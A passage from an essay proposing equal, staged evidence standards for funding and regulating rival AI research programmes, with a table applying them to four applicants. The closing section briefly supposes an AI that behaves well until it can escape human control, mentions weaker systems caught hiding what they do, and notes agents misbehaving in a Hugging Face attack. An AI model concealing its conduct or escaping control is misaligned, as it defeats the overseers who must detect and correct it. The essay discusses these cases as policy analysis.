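Opponents can also agree on a test before the work begins, so that neither side can dismiss the result afterward. Tests of the largest questions may not affect funding much, since participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration expected even their best tests to change their views very little. Narrower tests may be more useful. An agent foundations group and a group that studies trained networks could choose a problem together and let a third group judge whether a theory of agency had helped with it. Agreeing on tests works only for people whose opponents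 are willing to cooperate, so it does little for the least popular views.

### A policy in three stages

A funder or government can combine these rules by requiring more evidence when other people have more to lose. Pursuing an idea requires little evidence, a large grant requires more, and a law requires the most. The requirements at each stage are the same for every view.

1. **Pursuit.** Anyone may work on any idea. To get modest help, such as a referee's time or six months' salary, an applicant has to state the difficulties, answer the best critics, and say what would count for and against the idea. If too many people qualify, the funder draws lots.
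2. **Large funding.** A team that wants several years of support needs a record that people outside its camp can recognize as progress, judged against the effort it has had so far. It has to name something it will try to achieve by a certain date. The funder reserves a share for views that contradict her own.
3. **Coercive policy.** Anyone who wants a government to forbid or require something has to show that the harm is likely enough to justify the cost, and that the measure would reduce it. People who reject the theory must be able to examine the evidence. A ban that would be hard to reverse needs much more of it than a duty to report accidents.

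Passing a stage doesn't oblige anyone to believe the view. Researchers in different fields can also meet the same requirement with different kinds of evidence. To show progress, a mathematician might solve a problem that another group had failed to solve, and an economist might make a forecast that comes true.

A consistent policy would give high stakes equal weight for everyone who can show that those stakes are plausible. A larger possible loss lowers the probability a government needs before it acts, but that alone does not make competent research that might show the danger is not real less valuable.

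### Four applicants

The table applies the policy to agent foundations, two of its rivals, and one of the AI-written theories that newcomers send to LessWrong.

| Applicant | Pursuit | Large funding | Coercive policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | Qualifies | Qualifies for a fixed term if the group commits to a problem and a date | Theorems about idealized agents do not justify restrictions |
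| Normal technology view | Qualifies | Qualifies if the researchers make dated predictions | Evidence of slow adoption does not justify removing safeguards against misuse |
| AI ethics programme that audits products | Qualifies | Qualifies on past audits | Qualifies for rules about the harms it has measured |
| AI-written theory of machine consciousness | The author may continue, and gets help only if he meets the same conditions as everyone else | Does not qualify without a record | Does not qualify |

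An agent foundations group could cite logical induction as evidence that researchers in the field can solve hard problems. That would support a second grant, but not indefinite funding. If members of the group also want governments to halt AI development, they need evidence other than their theorems. Like anyone else, they could cite the attack on Hugging Face. It is good evidence for compulsory reporting of such incidents, but one attack that people detected and investigated is not enough to justify a general ban.

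The third stage should also apply to proponents of the normal technology view, even though they mostly oppose restrictions. If they persuaded a government to repeal a safety rule or to release a powerful model that nobody could recall, other people would bear the risk of their being wrong. The evidence should therefore be as strong as it would be for a restriction with equally serious and lasting consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably disagree, since they put the burden of proof on people who want to limit others' freedom. That principle is fair when someone risks only his own safety, but the people harmed by a released model would not have agreed to the risk.

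The evidence AI ethics researchers need depends on what they ask for. Error rates like those in the *Gender Shades* audit could justify requiring companies to test face analysis software on different groups before selling it to the police. A regulator should ask for current figures, though, because the companies later lowered their error rates. Such error rates could not justify stopping AGI development. If Gebru and Torres want a law that stops it, they need to meet the same standard of evidence as someone who wants that law because he fears extinction.

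The newcomer with the AI-written theory will usually fail at the first stage, because he can't state the difficulties or answer an unexpected question. If he can do both, he gets a lottery ticket even if every reviewer thinks he is wrong. The funder will sometimes waste money this way. If starter grants take 5 percent of her budget and people like him hold one ticket in fifty, they will cost her about a thousandth of the budget on average. That small expense is worthwhile because she doesn't have to decide in advance which of them will prove right, as Lykoudis did.

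### A catastrophe without warning

People who expect no warning have the most serious objection to this policy, which is that equal requirements are easier for some views to meet than for others. An auditor can measure a biased product this year, and an economist can count the firms that use AI. But if a dangerous system behaves well until it can escape human control, the evidence for restricting it will arrive too late. A government that asked everyone for the same evidence could then act in time against other dangers, but not against the worst one.

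Under a consistent policy, a government can require less certainty when the possible loss is larger, start with cheap measures that are easy to reverse, and decide in advance which findings would lead to stricter measures. These steps don't help if the findings never come, because the government would then have to restrict AI on the basis of an argument alone or accept the risk.

If it acted on the argument alone, it would need a reason to refuse the next person who predicted a catastrophe that would come without warning, and the newcomer on LessWrong could easily make such a prediction. A defender of AI risk research would say his argument is much better, and might add that researchers have already caught weaker systems hiding what they do. The second point is evidence, which the third stage allows him to use. The quality of his argument is a matter of judgment, and people who reject his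 conclusion will also have a say in that judgment.

So the policy could fail in the case that alignment researchers fear most. How much this should worry a government depends on how likely the first serious failure is to be impossible to recover from. The attack on Hugging Face gives some reason for hope, because the agents misbehaved openly enough for people to find out and respond, though a more capable system might have waited to misbehave.
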